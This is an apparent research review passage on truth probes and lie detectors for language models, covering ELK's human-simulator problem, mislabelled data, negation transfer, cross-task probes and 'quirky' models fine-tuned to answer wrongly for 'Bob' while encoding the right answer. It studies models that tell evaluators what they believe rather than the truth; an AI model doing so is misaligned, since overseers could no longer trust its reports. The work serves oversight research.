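The aether sentence comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, in which Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) collected claims that are false today but that a historical figure would have endorsed. An experimenter can look up the answers about Paris, lightning and the aether, and so can add statements like these to the training data. With enough of them, a probe that relies on likelihood, popular opinion or the model's output no longer fits the labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) call for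 training data of this sort, in which truth no longer correlates with other concepts. The program is harder to add, because a reviewer would have to find the bug to label it correctly.

### Direct translators and human simulators

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the same ambiguity in 2021 for something more powerful than a linear probe. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond, and one part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show. They add a second part, the reporter, which can read the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on simple cases, where a weak AI runs the building and they can follow everything it does.

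Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would answer these training questions perfectly. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it lies inside the building. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and computes what a person who saw them would conclude.

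In the simple cases, a person who sees the footage draws the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answer and have the same training loss. When a plan swaps the diamond for a fake that looks right on camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the labellers made even one mistake during training, the human simulator would have the lower loss, because it makes the same mistake.

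In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for AI agents that learn from an evaluator's feedback. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the agent itself considers most probable. Their counterpart of the human simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator believes. They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, an agent earns the most reward by giving the evaluator's answers even when they are wrong. Every agent capable enough to behave optimally in all circumstances therefore becomes a simulator of the evaluator.

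Another theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training may still produce the simulator if the training method doesn't favor any one of the agents that perform equally well. The program in the table is close to Friedl and colleagues' example. An agent trained only on correct labels for code may have learned to predict whether code works or what an engineer would say about it, and the training data don't determine which.

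The second theorem shows only that training may produce the simulator, and gives no probability. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favour any of the classifiers that fit the training data equally well, which is not the case for the usual linear probes. For example, suppose truth sets one entry of the activation to 1.5 or −1.5, popular opinion sets another to 1 or −1, and the two agree on every training statement. Many weight vectors then classify the training statements perfectly, but an L2 penalty favours the shortest vector that produces a given score, and its weights are in the ratio 1.5 to 1. A true statement that most people reject has the entries 1.5 and −1, so its score is proportional to 1.5 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 1.25, and the probe classifies it as true. If popular opinion had the larger entry, the probe would classify the statement as false.

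Difference-in-means gives the same direction in this example. So when the labels fit two features equally well, a supervised probe tends to find the more salient one. Salience also determines what an unsupervised probe finds, so labels offer less protection here than one might expect.

### A thousand statements, a hundred wrong labels

Mistakes in the labels make it possible to distinguish a probe that learns the label from one that learns the model's belief. If labellers mislabel 100 statements in a set of 500 true and 500 false ones, the effect on a probe depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern that the model represents.

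Random mistakes, such as slips of the keyboard, do little harm. A probe that reads truth agrees with 900 of the labels, or 90%, and is right about all 1,000 statements. A probe with enough weights can memorise the mistakes in its training data, but this doesn't help it with new statements. If a probe is right about a share a of the statements, it agrees on average with a share

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

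of the labels. A higher a always means higher agreement, so the labels understate how good the probes are but still rank them correctly, apart from chance.

The ranking changes if the labellers share popular misconceptions. If popular opinion is wrong about exactly the 100 mislabelled statements, 50 of them true and 50 false, a probe that reads popular opinion matches every label but is wrong about those 100 statements.

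| What the probe reads | Agreement with labels, random mistakes | Agreement with labels, popular misconceptions | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Popular opinion | 82% | 100% | 90% |

Training favors the same probe as this score does. The truth probe's lowest possible average cross-entropy loss is 0.33, which it reaches by giving each of its answers a probability of 0.9, while the popular-opinion probe can get close to zero. Testing on held-out statements doesn't reveal the problem if the same people label them, because those people make the same mistakes there.

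A supervised probe trained on these labels is therefore a misleading upper bound. An unsupervised probe that had found the truth would score 10 points lower than the supervised probe against the labels, even though it would be 10 points more accurate about the truth. Any further training that raised its score against the labels would make it less accurate.

Some supervised methods, such as difference-in-means, can classify a statement correctly even when its label is wrong. Take the same two entries as before, 1.5 or −1.5 for truth and 1 or −1 for popular opinion. Of the 500 statements labelled true, 450 are true and 50 are false. Their average truth entry is 1.2 and their average opinion entry is 1. The averages for statements labelled false are −1.2 and −1, so difference-in-means uses the weights 2.4 and 2. A true but unpopular statement scores 2.4 × 1.5 − 2 × 1 = 1.6, so the probe correctly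 classifies it as true. The probe classifies all 1,000 statements correctly, although its output matches only 900 of the labels.

Logistic regression with a weak penalty would instead match every label by using the opinion entry. With a very strong penalty it would behave like difference-in-means, but tuning the penalty for accuracy on held-out labels would select the weak one. Difference-in-means also keeps its advantage only if the truth entry is at least about 12% larger than the opinion entry. If the two were equal, the true but unpopular statement would score 1.6 − 2 = −0.4 and be classified as false.

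The 10% error rate keeps the arithmetic easy, and careful labellers should make far fewer errors. Still, Levinstein and Herrmann found "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch" in a well-made dataset of scientific facts, and that sentence is not clearly true.

Looking things up helps even if the labellers miss some misconceptions. If they correct k of the 100, truth matches 900 + k labels and popular opinion matches 1,000 − k, so truth predicts the labels better once k is more than 50.

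### Are the errors avoidable?

Christiano and colleagues think wrong labels are easier to handle than the tie between the two reporters. They propose to penalise only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and to train an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. They also say the tolerable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If it can learn from 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is good enough. A linear probe often needs only about 1,000 statements, few enough for several people to check each one.

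Christiano and colleagues also suggest looking for training examples with an unusually large influence on the result, and either discarding them or relabelling them more carefully. For truth probes, relabelling is safer, because discarding could remove correct labels. In the 1,000-statement example, if the labellers had corrected only 20 of the 100 misconceptions, those 20 correct labels would be outliers for a probe that tracks popular opinion.

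Checking labels more carefully can reduce mistakes, but it doesn't help a probe distinguish truth from human judgement when both fit the labels equally well. Labellers can probably avoid systematic errors on statements about cities and countries, but truth and human judgement coincide on those statements, so the result depends on which is more salient in the activations. Christiano and colleagues hope for a training method with a built-in preference for the direct translator. Such a method would still find the direct translator if the labels contained a few mistakes, just as difference-in-means found the truth above when truth had the larger entry.

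Researchers can also obtain labels that ordinary human judgement could not supply. If they plant a subtle bug in a program, they know the program is faulty even though reviewers don't. Later evidence can also settle whether a statement is true. Friedl and colleagues use the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it in 1846. Researchers can use statements that people once misjudged and later settled to test whether a probe's outputs match the earlier judgement or the facts.

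Such tests can rule out that a probe tracks the opinion of a reviewer or an astronomer of the time, but not that it tracks the opinion of somebody better informed, such as the person who planted the bug. A model trained on text about Neptune has also learned what later astronomers believe, so the test works best on facts that emerged after the model's training.

### Does the model represent what people would say?

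The premise that the model represents human judgement needs more support for linear probes than for Christiano and colleagues' reporter. The reporter is a neural network, so it can learn for itself how people reason from footage to conclusions, whereas a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activation's entries. If no such sum gives what people would say, no set of labels can train the probe to predict it.

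Christiano and colleagues discuss the possibility that the reporter reuses a model of human behaviour already in the predictor. They treat this as a side issue, because a reporter that simulates people on its own requires fewer assumptions and is harder to prevent. A linear probe, however, can only reuse an existing model. Whether the problem arises is therefore an empirical question, and it might not arise in a network whose predictions have nothing to do with people.

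Language models learn from text that people wrote, so representing what a writer believes should help them predict the next word. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with Alice's stated opinions are some evidence that a direction can track an opinion rather than the truth, though the probes may only have detected matching words. Representing what human raters would accept should also help a model that has learned to produce answers they rate highly.

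Requiring the probe to be linear can also rule out direct translation. If the predictor in the diamond example has one entry for each point in space, equal to 1 when the diamond is there and 0 otherwise, a linear probe can compute whether the diamond is in the building by giving a weight of 1 to every point inside and 0 to every point outside. Other human concepts may not be weighted sums of anything the model represents. The model might still have an entry for how a human would judge a question about such a concept, because predicting what people write requires it. The restriction to linear probes would then favour the human simulator.

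Some alternatives to truth are easier to exclude. Marks and Tegmark's plausibility control showed that likelihood alone can't explain the accuracy of their truth probes. Researchers can also test whether a probe tracks popular opinion, as long as experts can supply better labels. The argument is strongest for statements that even experts can't judge. For those, it leaves the supervised probe's output uncertain but doesn't show that it is wrong.

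### Removing the labels

Training without labels avoids learning the labellers' mistakes, but which feature the probe finds again depends on salience. Farquhar and colleagues' theorems imply that a CCS probe that tracks popular opinion can have as low a loss on the 1,000 statements as one that tracks truth. Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point about a probe that tracks "true and commonly believed", and argue that checking whether the probe's outputs obey all the rules of probability would not isolate truth either.

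In their own test of CCS, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes could reach a low loss without identifying truth. They trained probes on LLaMA-30B with pairs of simple sentences and their negations, and accuracy ranged from only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for the plain sentences and 0.04 for the negated ones, although only about half of the plain sentences were true, so the probe had learned to recognise negation. Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted the mean of each group, which should have hidden negation from the probes, but these probes had a hidden layer of 100 units and could use differences that remain when the means are equal.

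A supervised probe trained on balanced data would not make this mistake, because negation doesn't predict the labels. It also wouldn't learn a random word at the end of the prompt. Labels rule out every feature unrelated to human judgement and leave those that agree with it. Unsupervised training rules out fewer features, so a probe could learn either the random word or the labellers' opinions. Unsupervised training is better only when the labels are systematically wrong and the truth is more salient in the activations than the error.

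### Accurate probes of mistaken models

Even a probe trained on perfect labels can misread a model's beliefs when those beliefs are wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a person who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of whatever an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are excellent and rest entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not what he believes.

A linear probe can correct a model in a similar way. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 50 false health claims in a dataset and is right about the other 950 statements. A probe that read the model's beliefs would score 95%. If the dataset contains no true health claims, a supervised probe can score 100% by putting a large negative weight on an entry that marks health as the topic. The probe then rejects all 50 claims, although the model treats them as true.

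A supervised probe's accuracy is at best an upper bound on how well an unsupervised method can find the truth. A probe that perfectly identified the model's beliefs would score exactly the share of those beliefs that are true, and a probe that scores higher must be using something else. Nobody knows that share in advance, so the experimenter can't correct for it.

### What would make a representation a belief

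We can tell the uncle's beliefs from the forecasts by watching him buy shares, since he acts on his own predictions. Levinstein and Herrmann draw on three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023 for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The forecasts meet the first condition but not the second, because the uncle never uses them.

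*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) develops this into four criteria for beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion by degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why a model succeeds. Herrmann and Levinstein require it only on questions where the model should know the answer. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, without assuming the same about monetary policy. They also consider requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but reasonableness is much harder to test.

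Coherence means that the beliefs follow the rules of logic and probability. A probe that finds strong belief in "Paris is in France" should find strong disbelief in its negation. It should also give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should work on sentences joined by "and". Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for approximate coherence, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

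Uniformity requires that one method of reading beliefs work for every subject. A direction that meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail this criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein justify it by its usefulness, since we want to read beliefs on questions we can't answer, and can do so only if the method stays the same across subjects. A model might represent truth differently for different subjects, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

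To meet the use requirement, a representation must guide the model's output as a belief would. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined tests, a model advises someone who is about to go out in the rain. The experimenter shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using the representation. Such tests are hard to design in general, because what a model does with a belief depends on what else it is doing. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs, but their outputs would differ.

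These criteria don't automatically exclude the human simulator. A representation of what most people would say is accurate on easy questions and could be largely coherent and uniform. A model that predicts human text would also use it constantly. The use criterion separates this representation from the model's own belief only if the task depends on the facts rather than on what people would say.

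One such task could use the program with the hidden bug. An experimenter could have the model predict both what the program prints and what a reviewer writes about it, while pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction. If the predicted printout changes as the bug would change it, the model probably uses that direction to represent how the program works. If only the predicted review changes, the direction more likely represents the reviewer's opinion. Both might change, since the model may expect reviewers to notice a bug, so a change in the printout is more informative. The test doesn't require labels for programs with unknown bugs, but someone has to know how this bug should affect the printout.

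### Models without beliefs

Distinguishing the label from the model's belief assumes that the model has beliefs, which some researchers deny. Bender and colleagues, in a 2021 paper that Levinstein and Herrmann quote, described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together word sequences without reference to their meaning. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only predicts which words follow which, and so has no notion of truth. It may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but nobody would say that an encyclopedia literally knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

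Levinstein and Herrmann reply that one can't infer how a system works from what its training optimised. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people track the truth in many areas because it helps. Predicting text may likewise be easier for a system that distinguishes true statements from false ones. This rebuts the claim that models can't have beliefs, but doesn't show that any model has them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and leave the question of whether any model does to experiment.

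The experiments so far support weaker claims. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions, and treats this as evidence that it makes sense to study their beliefs. But consistency is only one of the criteria for belief, and popular opinion can be consistent too. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for what truth probes and behavioural tests show. They don't claim that models literally hold beliefs, and they say their probes may track coherence or likelihood. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

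Herrmann and Levinstein think there would be little point in describing a model as having beliefs if none of its representations met the four criteria. A supervised probe could still be useful, because someone who wants to know whether a program works doesn't need the model to believe anything, as long as the probe flags the faulty programs that reviewers approve.

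## Whether the probe carries over to negations, topics and tasks

Even someone who only wants to know which statements are true needs a probe that works on statements unlike its training data. Researchers test this by training a probe on statements where truth coincides with another property and evaluating it on statements where the two differ. For example, a plain statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" is true when it pairs a city with the country it belongs to. "The city of Paris is not in France" contains the same pairing but is false.

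If the probe detects truth, its AUROC should stay high on the new statements. If it detects a property that is unrelated to truth in those statements, the AUROC falls to about 0.5. If the property's relation to truth is reversed, the AUROC falls to about 0, because the probe still separates true statements from false ones but scores the false ones higher.

Scores slightly below chance can also result from how a balanced dataset is split. Suppose the dataset contains ten statements about India, five of them true, and the training set happens to include all five true ones and three false ones. Both statements left for testing are false, so a probe that has learned to associate India with truth gets them wrong. Marks explains some accuracies below 50% this way in the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*.

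### Probes that fail on "not"

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether probes carry over to negated statements, using a supervised method that Azaria and Mitchell had proposed. Its probes are small neural networks with three hidden layers, so they are more powerful than linear probes. Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on plain statements about six subjects, using activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA-30B. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on a seventh subject, scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated scientific facts.

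A probe that ignored the word "not" would do even worse, with an accuracy of about 18%, because it would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the plain one. A probe for "true and contains no negation", one of the alternatives to truth that Levinstein and Herrmann list, would classify every negated statement as false and score about 50%. The observed accuracy lies between these two figures, so neither explanation fits by itself.

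Levinstein and Herrmann then added the plain scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, and they concluded that the original probes had probably found something other than truth. But the training data now contained about 16,000 plain statements, so only 3% of it was negated, which makes this a weak test of the remedy. (Their CCS probes failed for a different reason, having mostly learned to recognise the negation.)

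### A direction that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions in activation space. They approximate the activation a of a statement by

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the mean activation of statements with the same topic and form. The label τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The direction t_P points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

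The product τp is 1 both for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. So t_P represents whether the statement would be true without "not", which here means whether the city is in the country. Truth is the XOR of that property and the presence of "not", up to a choice of sign.

For example, suppose t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1), with the means subtracted. The table shows how two difference-in-means probes score four statements.

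| Statement | Activation | Score, trained on plain statements: (1, 1) | Score, trained on both forms: (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The probe trained on affirmative statements classifies them perfectly but cannot tell true negated statements from false ones. Adding negated statements to the training data fixes this because t_P, the component that reverses sign under negation, cancels when we average over both forms.

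The result depends on the lengths of the two directions. Training on plain statements gives the direction t_G + t_P, and a true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P, so its score is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

The probe carries over to negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P. If the two are equally long, it performs at chance on negated statements, and if t_P is longer, it ranks false negated statements above true ones.

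The same calculation shows how many negated statements the training data should include. If a share n of the statements are negated, and half of the statements in each form are true, the probe's direction is t_G + (1 − 2n)t_P. The t_P term disappears when n is one half, but about 93% of it remains with the 3% in Levinstein and Herrmann's data. Their neural networks could have learned more from the few negated statements than difference-in-means would, but the small improvement is not surprising.

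Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares on layer 12 of an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. They used six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish words, each in plain and negated form. When they left one topic out of training and tested on it, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 on both forms. For t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 on plain statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Logistic regression trained on both forms did about as well as t_G, so balanced data was enough to make the probe work on negations without a special training method.

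In these AUROC tests, Bürger and colleagues subtracted each dataset's own mean. A probe also needs a threshold to classify individual statements, and the best threshold differs slightly between plain and negated statements, so they combined t_G with a direction that separates the two forms. The combined probe was 93.9% accurate on unseen topics, compared with 94.6% for ordinary logistic regression. CCS averaged 84.8% and varied much more between runs, but its gain over guessing was still 78% of logistic regression's. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes had done little better than guessing on the same kind of pairs, but Bürger and colleagues used a linear probe, a newer model and a much earlier layer.

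### Negation is handled partway through the network

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on plain statements about cities. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on other plain statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

The paper also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. If the directions are roughly at right angles, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, so the formula above predicts a backwards ranking at layer 7, chance performance at layer 12 and success in later layers. The probes' actual results were close to this prediction.

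The early probes have an AUROC near 1 on plain statements and near 0 on negated ones. This fits a probe that detects whether the city and the country belong together, at a point where the model has not yet combined this with "not". The paper describes these probes as mainly capturing whether a sentence is negated, but a probe that detected only "not" would have an AUROC of 0.5 on plain statements, since none of them contains the word.

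Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure on negations to the model rather than the probe. They trained four kinds of supervised probe on plain statements about one topic and tested them on the negations, using Bürger and colleagues' six topics and eight Llama models. The probes carried over on no topics in either version of Llama-2-7B, and on four in both versions of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B. They carried over on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently, and that simple probes are good enough to find it in those models.

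They count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient threshold. They also take Llama-3.1-8B's activations from layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Some topics should therefore score above 0.5 and others below, and a later layer might have given a higher count for the same model. All the layers they chose are somewhat before the middle of the network. The counts therefore suggest that more capable models handle negation by that depth, but weaker models might do so in later layers. Testing each model at every layer would show whether they do.

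Depth cannot explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because the layers they probed were among the last nine of 60. But their model was older, and their training data contained few or no negations.

Bao and colleagues also ran the control with an untrained network. On plain statements about animals, their probes had an AUROC of 1 with Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights. The wording of those statements therefore does not reveal the labels, but a probe that detects association instead of truth would also pass this control.

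### Why probes survive other changes

The formula isn't specific to negation, so we could replace p with any feature b, such as whether a statement begins with "Alice:" (1) or "Bob:" (−1). The product τb is 1 when the two features agree and −1 when they differ, so it contains the same information as their XOR. Suppose a model represents truth and this product equally strongly. A probe trained only on statements beginning with "Alice:" will use both, because they match the labels equally well. On statements beginning with "Bob:", the product has the opposite sign from truth, so the two contributions cancel and the probe falls to chance.

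Marks drew this consequence from the finding that probes can read XORs for which the model has no apparent use. If it held in general, a probe would need training data that varied in every feature the model represents, including those that seem unrelated to truth. In practice, probes usually still work when such features change. Marks's truth probe, trained on statements beginning with "Alice:", also worked on those beginning with "Bob:", but transfer from plain to negated statements was poorer.

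Differences in salience can explain this. If the XOR direction is a third as long as the truth direction, a true statement scores 1 + 1/9 = 1.11 on the training data and 1 − 1/9 = 0.89 after b changes, so the probe keeps 80% of its separation. Many small effects could still add up. With nine such features, all constant in training and all reversed in the test, the score would fall from 2 to 1 − 9/9 = 0. If only three of them reversed, it would fall to 1 + 6/9 − 3/9 = 1.33. Probes should then get gradually worse as the test data become less like the training data, which Marks says is what usually happens.

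Participants in the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggested several reasons why XORs might exist but be weak. One is interference between features that the same attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens) help compute. The presence of one feature slightly changes how strongly the model represents the other, and a probe can detect that difference even if the model doesn't use it. Another suggestion is that early layers compute many combinations in case later layers need them. Marks found no XOR of "Alice" and "not" after shuffling the model's weights, so a random network of this size does not produce it by accident.

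They also disagreed about whether this is a new kind of failure. Marks argued that it is, because b is constant in training and so cannot correlate with truth. The reply was that truth and its XOR with b do correlate in training, as in any other case where a classifier learns the wrong feature. Both views imply that the training data should vary as many features as possible, but Marks doubted that anyone could vary enough.

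Negation is a special case because the XOR is useful here. A model has to combine "not" with the rest of the sentence to understand it. In early layers, association is a stronger feature than truth, so a probe trained on plain statements learns association. With "Alice:" and "Bob:", truth is probably the stronger feature, so the same training finds truth.

### Features that belong to one topic

A probe trained on a single topic can also rely on features that mark truth only for that topic. Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P from the training activations and trained again on statements about cities. The new direction still separated true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics, even when the training data included negations. They therefore train on equal numbers of statements from each topic to reduce the influence of topic-specific features.

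The two directions explained more than 60% of the variance between the averages of true and false statements, but only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. An unsupervised method based on variance would therefore first have to remove most of the other variance.

### From statements to other tasks

Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain and negated statements from all six topics and tested them on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, the model gave 20 answers to each question from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of the accepted answers were correct. So only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, which shows that the probe had learned something that applies to trivia. But it still accepted almost two thirds of the wrong answers.

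On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge, the probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. The MMLU probes may have overfitted, because they had about 4,000 training examples for activations with 4,096 entries. The performance of a probe trained on the test task is therefore not always an upper limit for probes trained on other data.

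*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports similarly mixed results at layer 25. A probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of statement about cities, including negated ones. But a probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on the same kind of statement about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so their truth was partly decodable, but along a different direction.

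The prompt also affects how well probes carry over. In the paper, adding "Is the following correct?" before each statement produced probes for simple facts that were almost at right angles to those trained without the question. At some layers, the probes trained without the question also did much worse on activations from prompts that included it. But probes both trained and tested with the question carried over better from arithmetic to cities, with an average AUROC of 1.0.

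A preceding statement can also change a probe's reading. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) places affirmed or negated premises before the statement to be judged. Some sensitivity to the premises is desirable, since a relevant premise should change what a reader believes. The paper therefore examines whether the changes are coherent, and argues that a probe with incoherent readings has not revealed what the model believes.

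### Predicting the model's own mistakes

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) report the most negative results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained logistic regression probes on the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, using seven question-answering datasets. Probes carried over among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but in most other combinations they did much worse than a probe trained on the test task. They carried over poorly between the biology and mathematics datasets and the others.

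The directions differed too. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the two trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of general questions, had a similarity above 0.7. Pairs with a higher similarity tended to carry over better, but similarity accounted for only 35% of the variation in how much performance dropped. A similarity below 0.5 is also not enough to call two directions "orthogonal". Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so even 0.3 would be far from chance.

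Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to set most of them to zero. For most pairs of probes, the entries they used overlapped by less than 15%. Two probes can use different entries and still pick up the same truth signal, much as the 20 orthogonal CCS directions did, so the low overlap is only limited evidence that the probes pick up different signals.

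The model and layer don't explain the drop in AUROC. Azizian and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and with activations from three quarters of the way through the network, which is layer 24 in that model. *Testing the Limits* found good transfer from arithmetic to cities at layer 25 of the same model.

The labels do differ. In that experiment, and in Bao and colleagues' experiments with statements, the probe classifies statements the model did not write. Azizian and colleagues label the model's own answers as correct or incorrect. If the model gives the answer it takes to be true, a probe that read its latent belief would classify every answer as true and could not predict any mistakes. The probe has to detect signs that the model is likely to be wrong, and these may well differ between a long calculation and a question about an obscure film. Bao and colleagues' success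 on TriviaQA shows that the two targets overlap, since those answers also came from the model.

The studies also measure success differently. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.7 on a new task, and a probe trained on that task reaches 0.9. Bao and colleagues would count this as success because 0.7 is above chance (0.5), whereas Azizian and colleagues would report a loss of 0.2 relative to the probe trained on the task. The two conclusions are compatible because they use different baselines.

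In Azizian and colleagues' experiments, even probes trained on six of the seven tasks did substantially worse on the remaining task than a probe trained on it. No weighted combination of six probes, each trained on one of the other tasks, closed the gap. A single probe trained on all seven tasks did nearly as well as the seven separate probes, but so did a probe made by adding their weight vectors together. One set of weights can therefore work on all seven tasks without containing a truth direction that they share, so its success gives little reason to expect it to work on an eighth.

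## Models that say one thing and encode another

When a model outputs the answers it represents as true, a probe that predicts those outputs gives the same results as a probe that detects latent belief. Telling the two probes apart requires a model that encodes the right answer but outputs a wrong one. Researchers have produced such models by fine-tuning, by rewarding false answers and by prompting. Each experiment depends on evidence that the model represented an answer other than the one it gave as true.

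### The quirky models

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" language models, which answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. They wrote 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight base models on each dataset separately. This gave 96 models, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

Bob's errors follow rules that resemble plausible mistakes. When Bob appears in an addition prompt, the model should accept "37 + 15 = 62", where the first digit of the sum is one too high. When he appears in a prompt that asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the model's answer should depend only on whether the second sentence contains words such as "not" and "never".

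In the main test, the probes train on Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter of a dataset) and then have to classify Bob's hard ones (the hardest quarter). They never see a prompt with Bob's name during training. Mallen and colleagues express the result as the performance gap recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a supervised probe trained on Alice's prompts with correct labels and tested on her hard questions. The floor is the AUROC of a supervised probe trained to predict Bob's answers from his prompts. This floor differs from the score of an untrained probe because Bob's probe has learned his errors, and its AUROC measures how well those errors happen to agree with the truth.

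On average the floor is 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so the gap is 0.34. A probe that recovers 75% of it has an AUROC of 0.53 + 0.75 × 0.34, or about 0.79. The last column of the table comes from the same calculation.

| Probe | Training prompts | Gap recovered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 75% | 0.79 |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 72% | 0.77 |
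| Logistic regression on single texts | Alice, easy | 68% | 0.76 |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 54% | 0.71 |
| Top principal component | Alice, easy | 54% | 0.71 |
| Top principal component | all | 36% | 0.65 |
| CCS | all | 15% | 0.58 |

The measure is unreliable when the floor is close to the ceiling. On questions about capital cities, the floor is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.93, so a probe with a fairly high AUROC of 0.85 is scored as recovering −100% of the gap. Mallen and colleagues average the AUROCs before they compute the ratio, which keeps such datasets from dominating the overall figures.

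### Does the right answer survive in Bob's prompts?

Mallen and colleagues trained a supervised probe on Bob's prompts with the correct labels. Its AUROC was 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for Alice's prompts. The activations therefore encode the right answer nearly as clearly when the model is about to give the wrong one.

The addition dataset alone would be weak evidence of this. Its prompts put the name after the sum, so the model processes the sum before it reaches the name. Bob's rule also requires the true sum, because the model has to change that sum's first digit. But in the implication and contradiction dataset, the name comes first and Bob's rule doesn't use the right answer. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovers 86% of the gap there and 81% on addition, so neither the position of the name nor the form of the rule explains the result.

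These models give the right answers when the prompt names Alice, which is good evidence that they know them. But the fine-tuning rewarded correct answers for Alice throughout, so the computation that produces them stayed useful. A model that had learned only Bob's answers might gradually stop computing the correct ones, and these experiments can't rule that out.

Mallen and colleagues also used the probes to detect anomalies. They joined a probe's outputs from all layers into one vector, fitted a Gaussian distribution to these vectors on Alice's easy questions, and measured how far each new vector lay from it. With logistic regression, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.94. The three lowest AUROCs, from 0.78 to 0.85, came from datasets where the model behaved much the same for both names, which suggests that the method detects more than the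 change of name in the prompt.

### Why supervision on trusted examples won

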